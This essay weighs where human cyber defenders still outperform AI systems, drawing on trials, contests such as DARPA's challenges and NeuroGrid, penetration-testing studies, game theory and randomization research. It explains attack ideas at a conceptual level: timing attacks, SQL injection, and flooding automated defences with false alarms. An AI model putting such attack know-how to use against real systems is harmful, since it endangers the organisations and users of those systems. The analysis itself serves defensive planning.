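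The trial also included a small test of detection. A basic commercial alerting system raised no alerts about the agents' activity, so even an analyst with excellent judgement would have had nothing to assess if relying on it. A more advanced system detected some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

Neither trial measured how often the human reviewers were wrong, or what would have happened if a model had made the final decision, so the trials don't give a value for the human advantage A. They show that people who knew the systems were doing necessary work alongside the models used in mid-2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since surpassed. They also provide little evidence about response, because AISI's test copy had no real users to disrupt and the government departments fixed their code through their normal procedures.

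### Why response is different

David Chismon of the NCSC has made the most developed case for keeping people in charge of response. His September 2026 post, published by the NCSC, starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems ...". Defensive problems are political because a defender usually needs to change something that belongs to somebody else, whereas an attacker needs to know whether an exploit works.

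Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that automated tools are good at tasks with a clear measure of success, because they can keep trying until something works. Attacks have such a measure, such as whether the exploit works or the malicious program contacts its owner. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.4%, and the attacker will know which one did.

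Defenders often get no clear signal of whether a measure worked. Suppose a defender is 50% sure that resetting some passwords has removed an intruder, and that an intruder who remained would have a 70% chance of staying quiet for a week. A quiet week should raise the defender's confidence only to 59%. An AI system that tries 100 defensive measures and gets feedback like this will learn very little about which worked.

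Defenders also risk more than attackers when they make mistakes. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but defenders work on live systems, where a wrong move can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon's examples are a software fix that takes down the VPN (the encrypted connection that staff use to reach the company network from outside) and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He concludes that a human has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that each take down the company's IT, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

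The chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, raised a similar worry about speed in a letter to G20 finance ministers. The chair warned that faster patching could itself create operational problems if firms can't safely adapt their testing and recovery processes (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

The point about feedback is strong for response but weaker for hardening. A defender who patches a known fault can run the attack again and see clearly whether it still works. Even in response, the defender can easily check whether a disconnected machine is still sending traffic, but can't easily check whether the intruder is also somewhere else.

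The risk of an outage is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that people are more careful than machines, since people take down VPNs too. To settle this, researchers would have to score human and AI defenders on both stopping attacks and keeping services running. Some tests of AI defenders now measure both.

Accountability is the hardest part of the argument to assess. Under the definition used here, it counts as a human advantage only if it reduces losses, for example by making the decision-maker more careful. It can also increase losses, because an analyst whom the board will blame for an outage, but not for a slow response, has a reason to wait too long. A person can also be accountable for a policy without approving each use of it. Companies already let antivirus software quarantine files without asking, and a manager is responsible for that choice.

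### Five tests for automating an action

Chismon recommends starting automation with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports about current threats for human analysts. For anything riskier, the NCSC offers five tests: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these tests, with each word taken in its ordinary sense, to isolating a laptop and blocking a company's VPN. Isolating a laptop cuts it off from everything except the security team's tools.

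| Test | Isolating one laptop | Blocking the VPN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach: how many people and systems does it touch? | One employee | Everyone working remotely, and perhaps suppliers |
| Impact: how badly does it affect them? | The employee can't work online | Most of them can't work |
| Criticality: how essential is what stops? | Usually low | High if the company runs on remote work |
| Predictability: do we know what will happen? | Mostly | Less so, as forgotten services may use the VPN |
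| Reversibility: how quickly can we undo it? | Minutes, once somebody decides to | Possibly hours |

The laptop passes easily unless it runs payroll or hospital equipment. The VPN does badly on all five. Switching it off is harder to reverse than it looks, because the IT staff who would switch it back on may be working from home and connecting through it.

A defender can use the tests to make a rough estimate of what a mistake would cost, by multiplying the number of people affected (reach) by the cost per person per hour (impact and criticality) and the hours until the action can be undone (reversibility). If isolating a laptop stops one employee working for two hours at £50 an hour, a mistake costs £100. Wrongly blocking the VPN costs £300,000 if it stops 2,000 people working for three hours at the same rate. The estimate is less reliable when an action is less predictable, so an action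 with unknown side effects deserves a higher figure than the multiplication gives.

### When to wait for a person

Let p now be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C the cost of taking the action when there is no attack, and D the extra damage that a real attack does while the system waits for a person. Assume for the moment that the person always decides correctly. Acting at once then costs (1 − p)·C on average, and waiting costs p·D. (If the attack is real, the company pays for the disruption either way, so that cost cancels out.) Waiting is better if p·D < (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to

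wait if p < C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose a 30-minute wait for an analyst lets a real intruder do an extra £20,000 of damage. For the laptop, the threshold is 100 ÷ 20,100, or 0.5%, so the machine should isolate it at once if the probability that the alert is real is above 0.5%. For the VPN, the threshold is 300,000 ÷ 320,000, or 94%, so the machine should nearly always ask an analyst first.

D depends on how fast the attacker is. If the attacker could do £2 million of damage in the same half hour, the VPN threshold would fall from 94% to 13%. If the attacker can finish before the wait ends, waiting is no better than doing nothing.

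Real people make mistakes, so the rule needs more terms. Let m be the chance that the person misses a real attack, w the chance that they approve the action when there is no attack, and L the extra loss if nobody ever acts on a real one. Leaving out the person's wages, waiting is better than acting at once if

p·[(1 − m)·D + m·L] + (1 − p)·w·C < (1 − p)·C

In the earlier VPN example, suppose p is 50%, D is £20,000 and L is £1 million. Waiting for a person who misses 10% of real attacks and wrongly approves 5% of the time costs £66,500 on average, compared with £150,000 for blocking at once. But if the person's miss rate rises above about 27%, blocking at once becomes cheaper. An analyst who has stopped believing the alerts could easily miss that many, and one who approves whatever the AI recommends delays the response without improving the decision.

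When an attack is unlikely, the company should also consider ignoring the alert. At a probability of 1%, ignoring it costs £10,000 on average, while asking the same person costs about £16,000, mostly because the person sometimes blocks the VPN unnecessarily.

The idea of choosing when to wait before responding to an alert is older than AI agents. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because responding to every alert is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring every alert makes the detector useless.

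The rule can go badly wrong if a company applies it to one alert at a time. In the million-event example, each alert has a 0.98% chance of being real, which is above the laptop's threshold of 0.5%. If every alert concerned a different laptop, the machine would isolate about 10,000 laptops in a day. Each isolation seems to do little harm, but together they affect as many people as blocking the VPN. An attacker who understood the rule could set off false alarms to make the defender shut down its own company. An automated action therefore needs a limit on how often it can run before a person must review the alerts.

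Defenders can also combine a fast machine with a slower person. The machine immediately takes the cheap, reversible steps of isolating the laptop and suspending the one stolen VPN account, which gives the person more room to make the expensive decision about the whole VPN. If these steps cut the damage from waiting from £2 million to £200,000, the VPN threshold goes back up from 13% to 60%.

Official advice is similar. Information Security Buzz reports that May 2026 guidance from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy in the NCSC's interim guidance from August: the agent suggests and a person acts, the agent acts with approval for each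 step, or the agent acts alone. Under the waiting rule, one defensive system could need all three levels, acting alone on a laptop, asking for approval on a server and only making suggestions about the VPN.

There is a little evidence from practice that human review helps. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, AISI's report on an incident with an AI agent identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage. But that was one incident, and the people were checking an AI system that had misbehaved, so it doesn't show how well people decide under time pressure whether to risk an attack or an outage.

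The NCSC seems to regard the need for people in incident response as a problem to work on. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) announces a UK programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. The Record reports that these agents would work in real time under the control of the organisations that own the systems, so the owner stays responsible even when no person approves each step. Futurescot lists six capabilities that the programme requires, including AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time, and notes that some of the six need further research. Martin reports that the NCSC also plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved problems.

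## Creativity on unfamiliar problems

People can write down much of the local knowledge that helps them judge alerts, and a machine can then use it. Creativity looks harder to give a machine, because it matters most when nobody has seen the problem before. Researchers could test for creativity by defining it as solving a problem whose type of solution is not in the solver's experience or, for a machine, in its training data.

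A new problem can have a known type of solution. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the delay therefore needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 208 in all, whereas trying every possible password could take 26⁸ guesses, about 209 billion. The first person to think of such a timing attack had to be creative, but anyone who has read about timing attacks can use one on a program released yesterday without being creative.

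### Why unfamiliar problems should favour people

Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, uses timing attacks to illustrate that people can think of new kinds of fault to look for, while a machine looks only for the kinds it was programmed to find. This argument needs updating for modern language models, which aren't given a fixed list of faults. A model learns from examples, so it should do best on problems that resemble many of them. A person with little relevant experience may still work out a solution by thinking about how the system behaves.

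Even if this is right, people need not do better overall. A solver's chance of success is

(1 − u)·k + u·n

where u is the share of problems that are unfamiliar, k is the success rate on familiar problems and n is the success rate on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a machine solves 90% of familiar problems and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while a person solves 60% and 40%. The person is twice as good at the unfamiliar problems but does better overall only if u is above 60%.

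The value of u also differs between solvers. A model trained on most published writing about security will find fewer problems unfamiliar than an analyst who has worked on three kinds of system. If u is 10% for the machine and 40% for the person, the machine succeeds 83% of the time and the person 52%.

Attackers also affect u. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, so u is probably small for most organisations. But an attacker who studies one defensive model can look for problems it handles badly, as human players have done with very strong Go programs.

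Security contests approximate unfamiliar problems by setting new puzzles with no published solutions. The test is imperfect because whoever writes a puzzle has a solution in mind, often a variation on a known technique. The hardest puzzles are the best evidence, since people who know the standard techniques still fail to solve them.

### Mayhem against human teams

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking contest for machines only, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2016 final, seven systems had to find faults in the programs they were given, rewrite the programs to remove them, and attack their opponents' rewritten versions, over more than 95 rounds. Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

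Mayhem came last there, behind 14 human teams. The organisers, LegitBS (2016), gave it a final score of 72,047, which was 2% below the 73,368 of the team just above it and 37% below the 113,555 of the winners, PPP. Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

Mayhem combined fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path. In the machine-only contest, fuzzing made the final discovery of 67% of the bugs Mayhem found, often after symbolic execution had got past an obstacle in the code.

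Brumley, who also mentored PPP, recalls that the human team suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. Brumley concludes that people are better at deciding where to look, and machines are better at searching there. He knew both sides well, but his conclusion is based on his own account of a single contest.

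Language models later showed a similar split. In a June 2025 contest run by Airbnb, Anthropic's Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. It had solved nothing in the DEF CON qualifier that April. Under the definition, a machine that knows the familiar solutions and little else would solve many puzzles quickly and then stall, as Claude did in the Airbnb contest, though the remaining puzzles may just have been longer. The Decoder describes another 2025 contest in which four of the six AI teams, competing against about 150 human teams, solved nearly every challenge. The machines' results evidently depended on how hard the organisers made the puzzles.

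### NeuroGrid and its ratios

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025, gave a much larger comparison. Hack The Box, which ran it, sells security training, and its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* uses the results to recommend training. The contest had 36 challenges in nine subjects. Of the teams that tried at least one challenge, 958 consisted only of people and 120 used AI agents under human supervision. The contest therefore compared people with AI-assisted people, and its results show only indirectly what the AI could do by itself.

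One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. On average, though, the AI-assisted teams were well ahead. Hack The Box published several ratios that seem to disagree but compare different things:

| AI-assisted advantage | What it compares | Which teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 | Share of teams solving a challenge, as a ratio for each challenge, then averaged | All that tried at least one challenge |
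| 1.69 | The same | Top 5% |
| 1.7 | Average share of challenges solved (27% against 16%) | Those that solved at least one |
| 1.4 | Speed, from median solving times | All that solved the challenge in question |
| 4.1 | The same | Top 5% |

The 3.2 ratio is higher than most people would guess from the overall solving rates because it gives every challenge equal weight. Suppose 40% of AI-assisted teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, and 4% and 1% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3. But the solving rates across both challenges average 22% for AI-assisted teams and 10.5% for human teams, a ratio of 2.1. The 3.2 is also higher because 54% of the human-only teams solved nothing.

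The speed figures conflict with press accounts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. Perhaps one figure is a median and the other a mean. For example, if five human teams each take 1.4 hours, and five AI-assisted teams take 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10 hours, the AI-assisted teams are 1.4 times as fast by the median but half as fast by the mean. IT Brief New Zealand reports that weaker AI-assisted teams often got stuck in unproductive loops, which would produce a few very long times.

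### Does NeuroGrid show that people are more creative?

Hack The Box attributes the human lead on the hardest problems to a "Creativity Moat". The perfect human score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because human-only teams outnumbered teams with AI eight to one. Even if AI had made no difference, the best of the 1,078 teams would have had an 89% chance of being human-only.

The three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved are more interesting. If 1% of teams of either kind could solve a challenge, there would be a 30% chance that all 120 AI-assisted teams failed at it, so one such failure would mean little. If the AI-assisted teams had kept their usual threefold advantage, 3% of them could solve it, and the chance that they all failed would be less than 3%. Three such failures do suggest that something about those challenges made them too hard for the AI tools of 2025, and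 the people on those teams didn't make up for it.

The other figures fit the creativity explanation less well. If hard challenges need more creativity, the AI advantage should be smallest on them. The ratio was 2.40 on "Very Easy" challenges, peaked at 3.89 on "Medium" and fell to 2.97 on "Hard", still higher than on the easiest ones. Hack The Box also names coding and reversing (working out what an unfamiliar program does) as creative subjects in which the best people nearly matched AI. But AI-assisted teams still solved those challenges about twice as often, with ratios of 2.09 and 2.17. The smallest advantage in any subject was 1.68, in forensics (reconstructing an intrusion from the traces it left).

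Hack The Box's next large contest, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark for companies' security teams, can't settle the question. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams registered AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26.1 hours in 2024.

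The agents submitted only 4.2% of the correct answers. AI may have helped with more, since people could have used it and then submitted answers from their own accounts. Hack The Box warns that the challenges and competitors changed between years and that the agents may not have caused the better results. Strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers both contests, but its August 2026 headline is based on the NeuroGrid result from nine months earlier.

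### Ten professionals on a real network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a working university network of about 8,000 machines, with no planted faults, instead of puzzles. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours looking for ways in, and the researchers tested several AI systems on the same task. In their own system, ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, and a separate stage checks each finding.

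The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, with 95.2 points to the top professional's 111.4. The total is the sum of two scores, one for how serious the faults were and one for how difficult they were to find and exploit. The difficulty score is the closer of the two to creativity, and the same version came third on it, with 41.2 points to the top professional's 67.4. The top professional had done a good deal of scouting before the official start, so some of that lead came from extra time. Two of the 11 faults this version reported were not valid.

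The researchers then investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some faults that people found. They chose four of these faults and gave the cheaper version of ARTEMIS hints of varying strength. It found each fault at least once, so they concluded that it had trouble recognising where a fault might be, not exploiting it. This matches Brumley's view of Mayhem. But the faults were of well-known types, and failing to notice familiar problems isn't quite a lack of creativity.

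Some of the differences came from tools. Eight of the ten professionals broke into a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, which ARTEMIS couldn't use properly because ARTEMIS worked by typed commands. Typed commands helped it in another case. Six professionals exploited a fault in one server but gave up on an older server with the same fault, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers wouldn't connect. ARTEMIS got into the older server with a command that skips the security check, which might have been credited as ingenuity if a person had done it.

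The professionals also tended to find different faults. Together they found 49 distinct faults, but nobody found more than 13, and most faults were each found by only one or two people. This is a reason to employ several people with different habits. But a fair comparison would also pool the findings of several different AI systems.

The study's sample was also too small for statistical tests, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional, while the $18-an-hour version beat only half of the professionals.

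### What newer models can do

Lin and colleagues used models that are now well out of date. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which ran on GPT-5, solved 48.6% of Cybench, a public set of contest puzzles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to solve all of it. Just Security reports that leading models scored near zero on another set of expert-level challenges until mid-2025, and 60% by late autumn that year.

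AI's progress in hacking contests has been uneven. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the main division of the Codegate finals in Seoul (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

Finding unknown vulnerabilities in real products is a better test of creativity than solving old puzzles, because a model may have seen the puzzles' solutions in training. Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted faults. It solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some challenges could be solved with known vulnerabilities, but GPT-6 Astra also discovered several new ones. One let an attacker run commands on servers that use a popular database. Another let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

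Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest group. This could reflect a limit on the models' creativity, but Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were not very accurate for these models. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

Under the strict definition, most of this may still not count as creative. The database vulnerability was a memory-corruption fault, in which an attacker can make a program overwrite parts of its own memory. People have exploited such faults for decades. The model found a new example of a known type, as human researchers usually do.

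Zero Energy, the AISI range that two models solved, comes closer to testing the method a creative person would use. With no planted route to follow, the models got through by forming and testing hypotheses, and Zorz reports that they drew on cryptography and operating system internals. A model could have learned this general method from its training data without having seen the particular solution. But people also learn general methods and apply them to new problems, so the models' work should count as creative if the same work by a person would.

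The remaining human lead could be on problems that the general method takes too long to solve, or in noticing that a problem exists at all. A commercial test gives some sign that AI models still have large gaps. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) covers 100 private exercises that no model can have trained on. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of them by 25 November. BB Arena sells exercises for training AI models, so it gains from showing that they need more training. It also counts an exercise as solved only if the model completes all four stages, and a model that passed each stage 68.5% of the time would solve 22% of the exercises. The test has no human baseline, so its score doesn't show that people would do better.

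### From attack puzzles to defence

Unlike people solving attack puzzles, defenders also have to keep systems working for their users. The Cyber Grand Challenge scored both security and function, and a system lost points if its repair broke the program or slowed it down. Mayhem therefore tested whether its repairs removed functions or reduced speed. If a repair slowed the program by more than 5%, Mayhem might score higher by leaving the fault in place.

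NeuroGrid's results hint that performance varies a lot between defensive jobs. Two of its nine subjects, secure coding and forensics, were close to defenders' ordinary work. The AI advantage was the largest of the nine in secure coding, at 5.15, and the smallest in forensics. If this carries over to real organisations, AI will help more with hardening than with investigating intrusions.

Defenders can use creativity to harden a system by finding a flaw, inventing a protection or redesigning the system to remove a whole class of flaws. One of the faults in the ARTEMIS study, an SQL injection on a login page, can illustrate all three. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written page pastes whatever the user types into a command, so an attacker can type a piece of SQL and make the database reveal passwords. A defender who finds the flaw can repair that page. A new protection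 might be a filter that blocks suspicious input to any page. In a redesign, every page would send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

Attack skill helps defenders most directly in finding flaws, since attackers and defenders are searching for the same thing. AISI's staff, for example, had models look for flaws in their own research platform. Repairing flaws is harder. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems had to find and repair flaws planted in real software. DARPA reports that in the 2025 final they found 86% of the flaws and repaired 68% of those, up from 37% and 25% in the 2024 semifinal.

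DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 54 faults found and 43 repaired, which would mean the systems repaired 80% of what they found. The 68% is probably a share of all the planted faults, because both percentages fit these counts if there were 63 planted faults. The systems also found 18 real faults that nobody had planted, and an average repair took 45 minutes.

Inventing a protection is closer to what most people mean by creativity than applying one is. Mayhem, for example, applied protections that people had invented. One was the stack canary, a secret value that a program stores next to memory an attacker might overflow. The program stops if the value has changed, because the change shows that something has overwritten it. Mayhem could add canaries to programs before it had found any fault in them.

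Even if people remain much better than machines at inventing protections, not every SOC needs an inventor, because one researcher can have the idea and machines can apply it everywhere. The human advantage would then belong mainly to the people who design security tools, and ordinary companies would benefit from it by installing those tools.

Redesigning a system can protect it far better than finding flaws one by one. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, 15 of them SQL injections. If the defender repairs 80% of the 20, four remain, and an attacker with a 50% chance of finding each one gets in 94% of the time. If a redesign first removes all the SQL injections and the defender repairs 80% of the other five, only one flaw remains and the attacker gets in 50% of the time.

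Carrying out the redesign is often harder than thinking of it. Programmers have known for decades how to keep commands and user text separate, yet the university's login page still had the flaw in 2025. Somebody has to find every page that queries the database, rewrite it and check that nothing else breaks. For flaws like this one, a machine that could do the rewriting cheaply and reliably would probably help defenders more than a person with a new idea.

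## Unpredictability and the attacker who learns

An attacker who can't find a flaw in a company's systems can still look for patterns in how its defenders work. Few organisations have enough people to watch every system closely, so they have to choose what to check each day. If an analyst checks the payroll server only on Mondays, an intruder who notices can work on it on Tuesdays. Human defenders would have an advantage if people were harder to predict than machines. To test that, we first need to know how unpredictable a defender should be and how much a habit helps an attacker.

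### A game with two servers

Suppose a company has two servers, A and B, and one analyst, who can guard only one of them each night. An attacker targets one server a night without knowing which one the analyst is guarding. The attack fails if that server is guarded; otherwise it succeeds and costs the company £300,000 for A or £100,000 for B.

| | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
| --- | --- | --- |
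| Analyst guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Analyst guards B | 3 | 0 |

If the analyst always guards A, the attacker will hit B every night and the company will lose 1 each time. The analyst can do better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of guarding A. An attack on A then costs 3(1 − q) on average, and an attack on B costs q. An attacker who knows q will pick whichever is larger. Raising q makes attacks on A less costly and attacks on B more costly, so the analyst does best where the two are equal:

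3(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 3/4

The analyst should guard A three quarters of the time, and the company then loses 0.75 a night whichever server the attacker hits.

A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The analyst's plan is also the minimax strategy, which makes the worst expected loss as small as possible. No other plan can guarantee a smaller loss, because an attacker who hits A on a random quarter of nights can make the company lose 0.75 on average whatever the analyst does. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that the smallest average loss one side can guarantee equals the largest the other can force in every two-player game with a finite number of options where one side's loss is the other's gain.

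The analyst could even publish the figure of three quarters without losing anything by it. Only each night's choice has to stay secret.

Getting the frequencies right isn't enough if the attacker can predict the order. Suppose the analyst guards A, A, A, B and then repeats. An attacker who has learned the order hits B on the first three nights, for 1 each, and A on the fourth, for 3. The company loses 6 over four nights, or 1.5 a night, which is twice the optimum.

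Exploitability measures this weakness as how much more a player loses to the best possible opponent than it would by playing optimally. The repeating schedule has an exploitability of 1.5 − 0.75, or 0.75.

Less obvious habits also increase losses. Suppose the analyst varies the order and guards A three quarters of the time, but never guards B two nights running. After a night at B, the attacker knows that the analyst will be at A, so he attacks B and the company loses 1. After a night at A, the analyst moves to B a third of the time, so if the attacker hits A, the company loses 3 × 1/3 on average, which is also 1. The habit therefore raises the average loss from 0.75 to 1.

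| Schedule | Loss per night to the best attacker | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard A at random three quarters of the time | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always guard A | 1 | 0.25 |
| Guard A three quarters of the time, but never B twice running | 1 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin each night | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Repeat A, A, A, B | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Alternate between A and B | 2 | 1.25 |

Randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomizing. Tossing a coin to decide which server to guard leads to greater losses than always guarding A, because it leaves A, the valuable server, open half the time.

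The attacker also needs time to discover a habit. If the choices were random, each night at B would have a one in four chance of being followed by another night at B. An attacker who has seen 11 nights at B, none of them followed by another, can be fairly confident that this is a habit, because it would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Collecting that evidence takes around 44 nights.

The case for randomising also assumes that the attacker has to choose a target. The AI-assisted attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 tried everything they came across. If an attacker hits both servers every night, the random schedule loses 1.5 on average, while always guarding A loses only 1. Randomising still helps if catching the intruder on one server lets the analyst protect the other in time.

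### How random people are

People who try to be random tend to switch between options too often, much like the analyst who never guards B twice running. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments that asked adults to produce random sequences, often by imagining something like a series of coin tosses. The sequences ranged from 20 to 2,520 items, with 2 to 26 options. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, and most found too much switching.

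The one experimenter who reported that people randomize well had them stamp X or O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored subjects kept using the stamp they were already holding, which would have cancelled out the usual tendency to switch.

The review is good evidence that the bias exists but poor evidence about its size or cause. Any two of the experiments differed in more than one respect, so Wagenaar thought comparisons between them were questionable. Some researchers attributed the bias to the limits of short-term memory, while others thought that people try to use each option equally often within short stretches.

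The subjects in these experiments also got no feedback. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) asked students to type random sequences of two numbers, and at first they all failed. But when Neuringer showed them their scores on five or ten statistical measures, they learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those measures. So people can learn to behave randomly, at least on the measures they are shown, but few analysts get statistical feedback on their own habits.

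A simple machine can exploit people's patterns. In 1953, the mathematician Claude Shannon described one that guessed whether a player would move a lever left or right. It scored a point when it guessed correctly, and the player scored when it didn't. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that the machine searched the player's past moves for patterns and predicted that they would continue. Against someone who changes direction 60% of the time, a machine that always predicts a change will win 60% of the points. A player who chooses each move by coin toss limits any machine to half the points in the long run. Boing Boing calls the game very difficult to beat, but this is an impression, not a measured win rate.

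### Experts with something at stake

Perhaps people do better when they have years of practice and care about winning. Professional tennis allows a test because serving closely resembles the two-server game. The player serving aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver must guard both sides. If the receiver divides attention optimally, the serving player should win equally often in each direction, just as attacks on A and B cause the same expected loss when the analyst plays optimally.

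*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) examined 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top players. It divided the serves into 40 groups by who was serving and from which side of the court. Overall, servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the 40 groups, and chance alone would produce about two.

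But even these players changed direction too often for the order of their serves to be random. They still did much better than people in a laboratory. Walker and Wooders ran the same tests on an earlier experiment in which 50 people played a card game 105 times each for five cents a win. Ten of the 50 had significantly unequal win rates, and 15 played in a significantly non-random order, whereas chance would produce two or three of each.

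Footballers taking and facing penalties have come closest to the theory. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 penalty kicks, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues, and tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers involved in at least 30 each. Success rates differed significantly between the two sides for three of the 42 players, compared with the two expected by chance. Goalkeepers dived to the kicker's weaker side 42.3% of the time, and the theory predicted 42.0%. The players' choices also showed no dependence on their earlier ones.

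This may be partly because penalties are rare. Most of the players took part in no more than 15 or 20 a season, against changing opponents, so they had little reason to think about their last choice. An analyst who chooses every night is more like a tennis player. The records are also short. If a kicker who uses both sides equally changed sides in 22 of 37 chances, he could have a habit of changing 60% of the time, but coin flips would produce at least that many changes about one time in six.

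More data has made the tennis players look less random. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Nash at Wimbledon*, confirmed the equal win rates with nearly half a million serves and found that better players came closer to the theory, but the order of serves was again not random. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, challenged even the equal win rates, finding that most of the elite servers they studied had better chances with some serves than with others. They had about ten times as many serves for each pair of players as Walker and Wooders, included serves aimed at the receiver's body, and accounted for the score and the two previous serves.

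Anderson and colleagues then calculated which serve would work best in each situation. If Rafael Nadal had followed the calculation and Novak Djokovic had kept returning the same way, Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71%. Djokovic is the defender because the receiver has to spread limited attention over several targets. With enough records, a computer could find gaps in the defence of one of the world's best players that Nadal had not fully exploited.

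The calculated serves are themselves predictable, so Djokovic would soon have changed how he returned them. Anderson and colleagues don't advise professionals to adopt these serves. They also suggest that some of the patterns in tennis may not be mistakes. A serve may be easier to hit, or to return, if it goes to the same place as the last one, so even an ideal player might not choose each serve independently.

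For defenders, the most important difference between sport and security is probably feedback. A tennis player finds out within seconds whether each choice worked, thousands of times a year, while an analyst who guarded the wrong server may not find out for months. The laboratory subjects are therefore a better guide than Djokovic to how random an ordinary analyst's choices would be.

### Language models have the same problem

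Language models are very bad at mixed strategies without help, even though they choose each word partly at random. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight switched almost completely from "0" to "1" as the requested probability passed 50%. For one model, they also turned up the setting that controls how varied its output is, but this had almost no effect.

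In the two-server game, a model like this could work out that it should guard A three quarters of the time but still guard A every night. Each decision would look reasonable on its own, but the attacker could keep attacking B indefinitely.

Newer models still do this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, none of which is its developer's strongest model. Without a source of random numbers, none of the six could reliably follow the probabilities it was given. One model wrote that the best strategy was in effect to toss a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and picked the option with the bigger prize.

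Foster also showed the models their own earlier choices, which might have helped them correct the balance, but they overcorrected, much as people do. When asked for an even split, five of the six models changed their answer between 80% and 99% of the time. One model, Gemma 4, produced 48 sequences of ten choices, all with exactly five of each option. Random draws would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48.

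People and models also make the same mistake in choosing probabilities. In Foster's game, when one player's prize for an option rises, that player should still choose it only half the time, because the opponent will guard against it more. At the highest prize, the models chose it between 95% and 99.7% of the time. In the 2001 experiment that the game came from, people chose it 96% of the time. An attacker with this weakness would attack server A far too often, and the analyst could stop most attacks by always guarding A.

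Defenders shouldn't count on that weakness, because it is easy to fix. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number. When told what probabilities to use, the models missed them by an average of 15 to 19 percentage points without the tool and 1 to 3 with it. Results were mixed in the game, where the models chose whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of the decisions where the prizes were unequal. An opponent who had studied past choices could still gain between 4% and 14% against four of the models, but had no clear gain against the other two.

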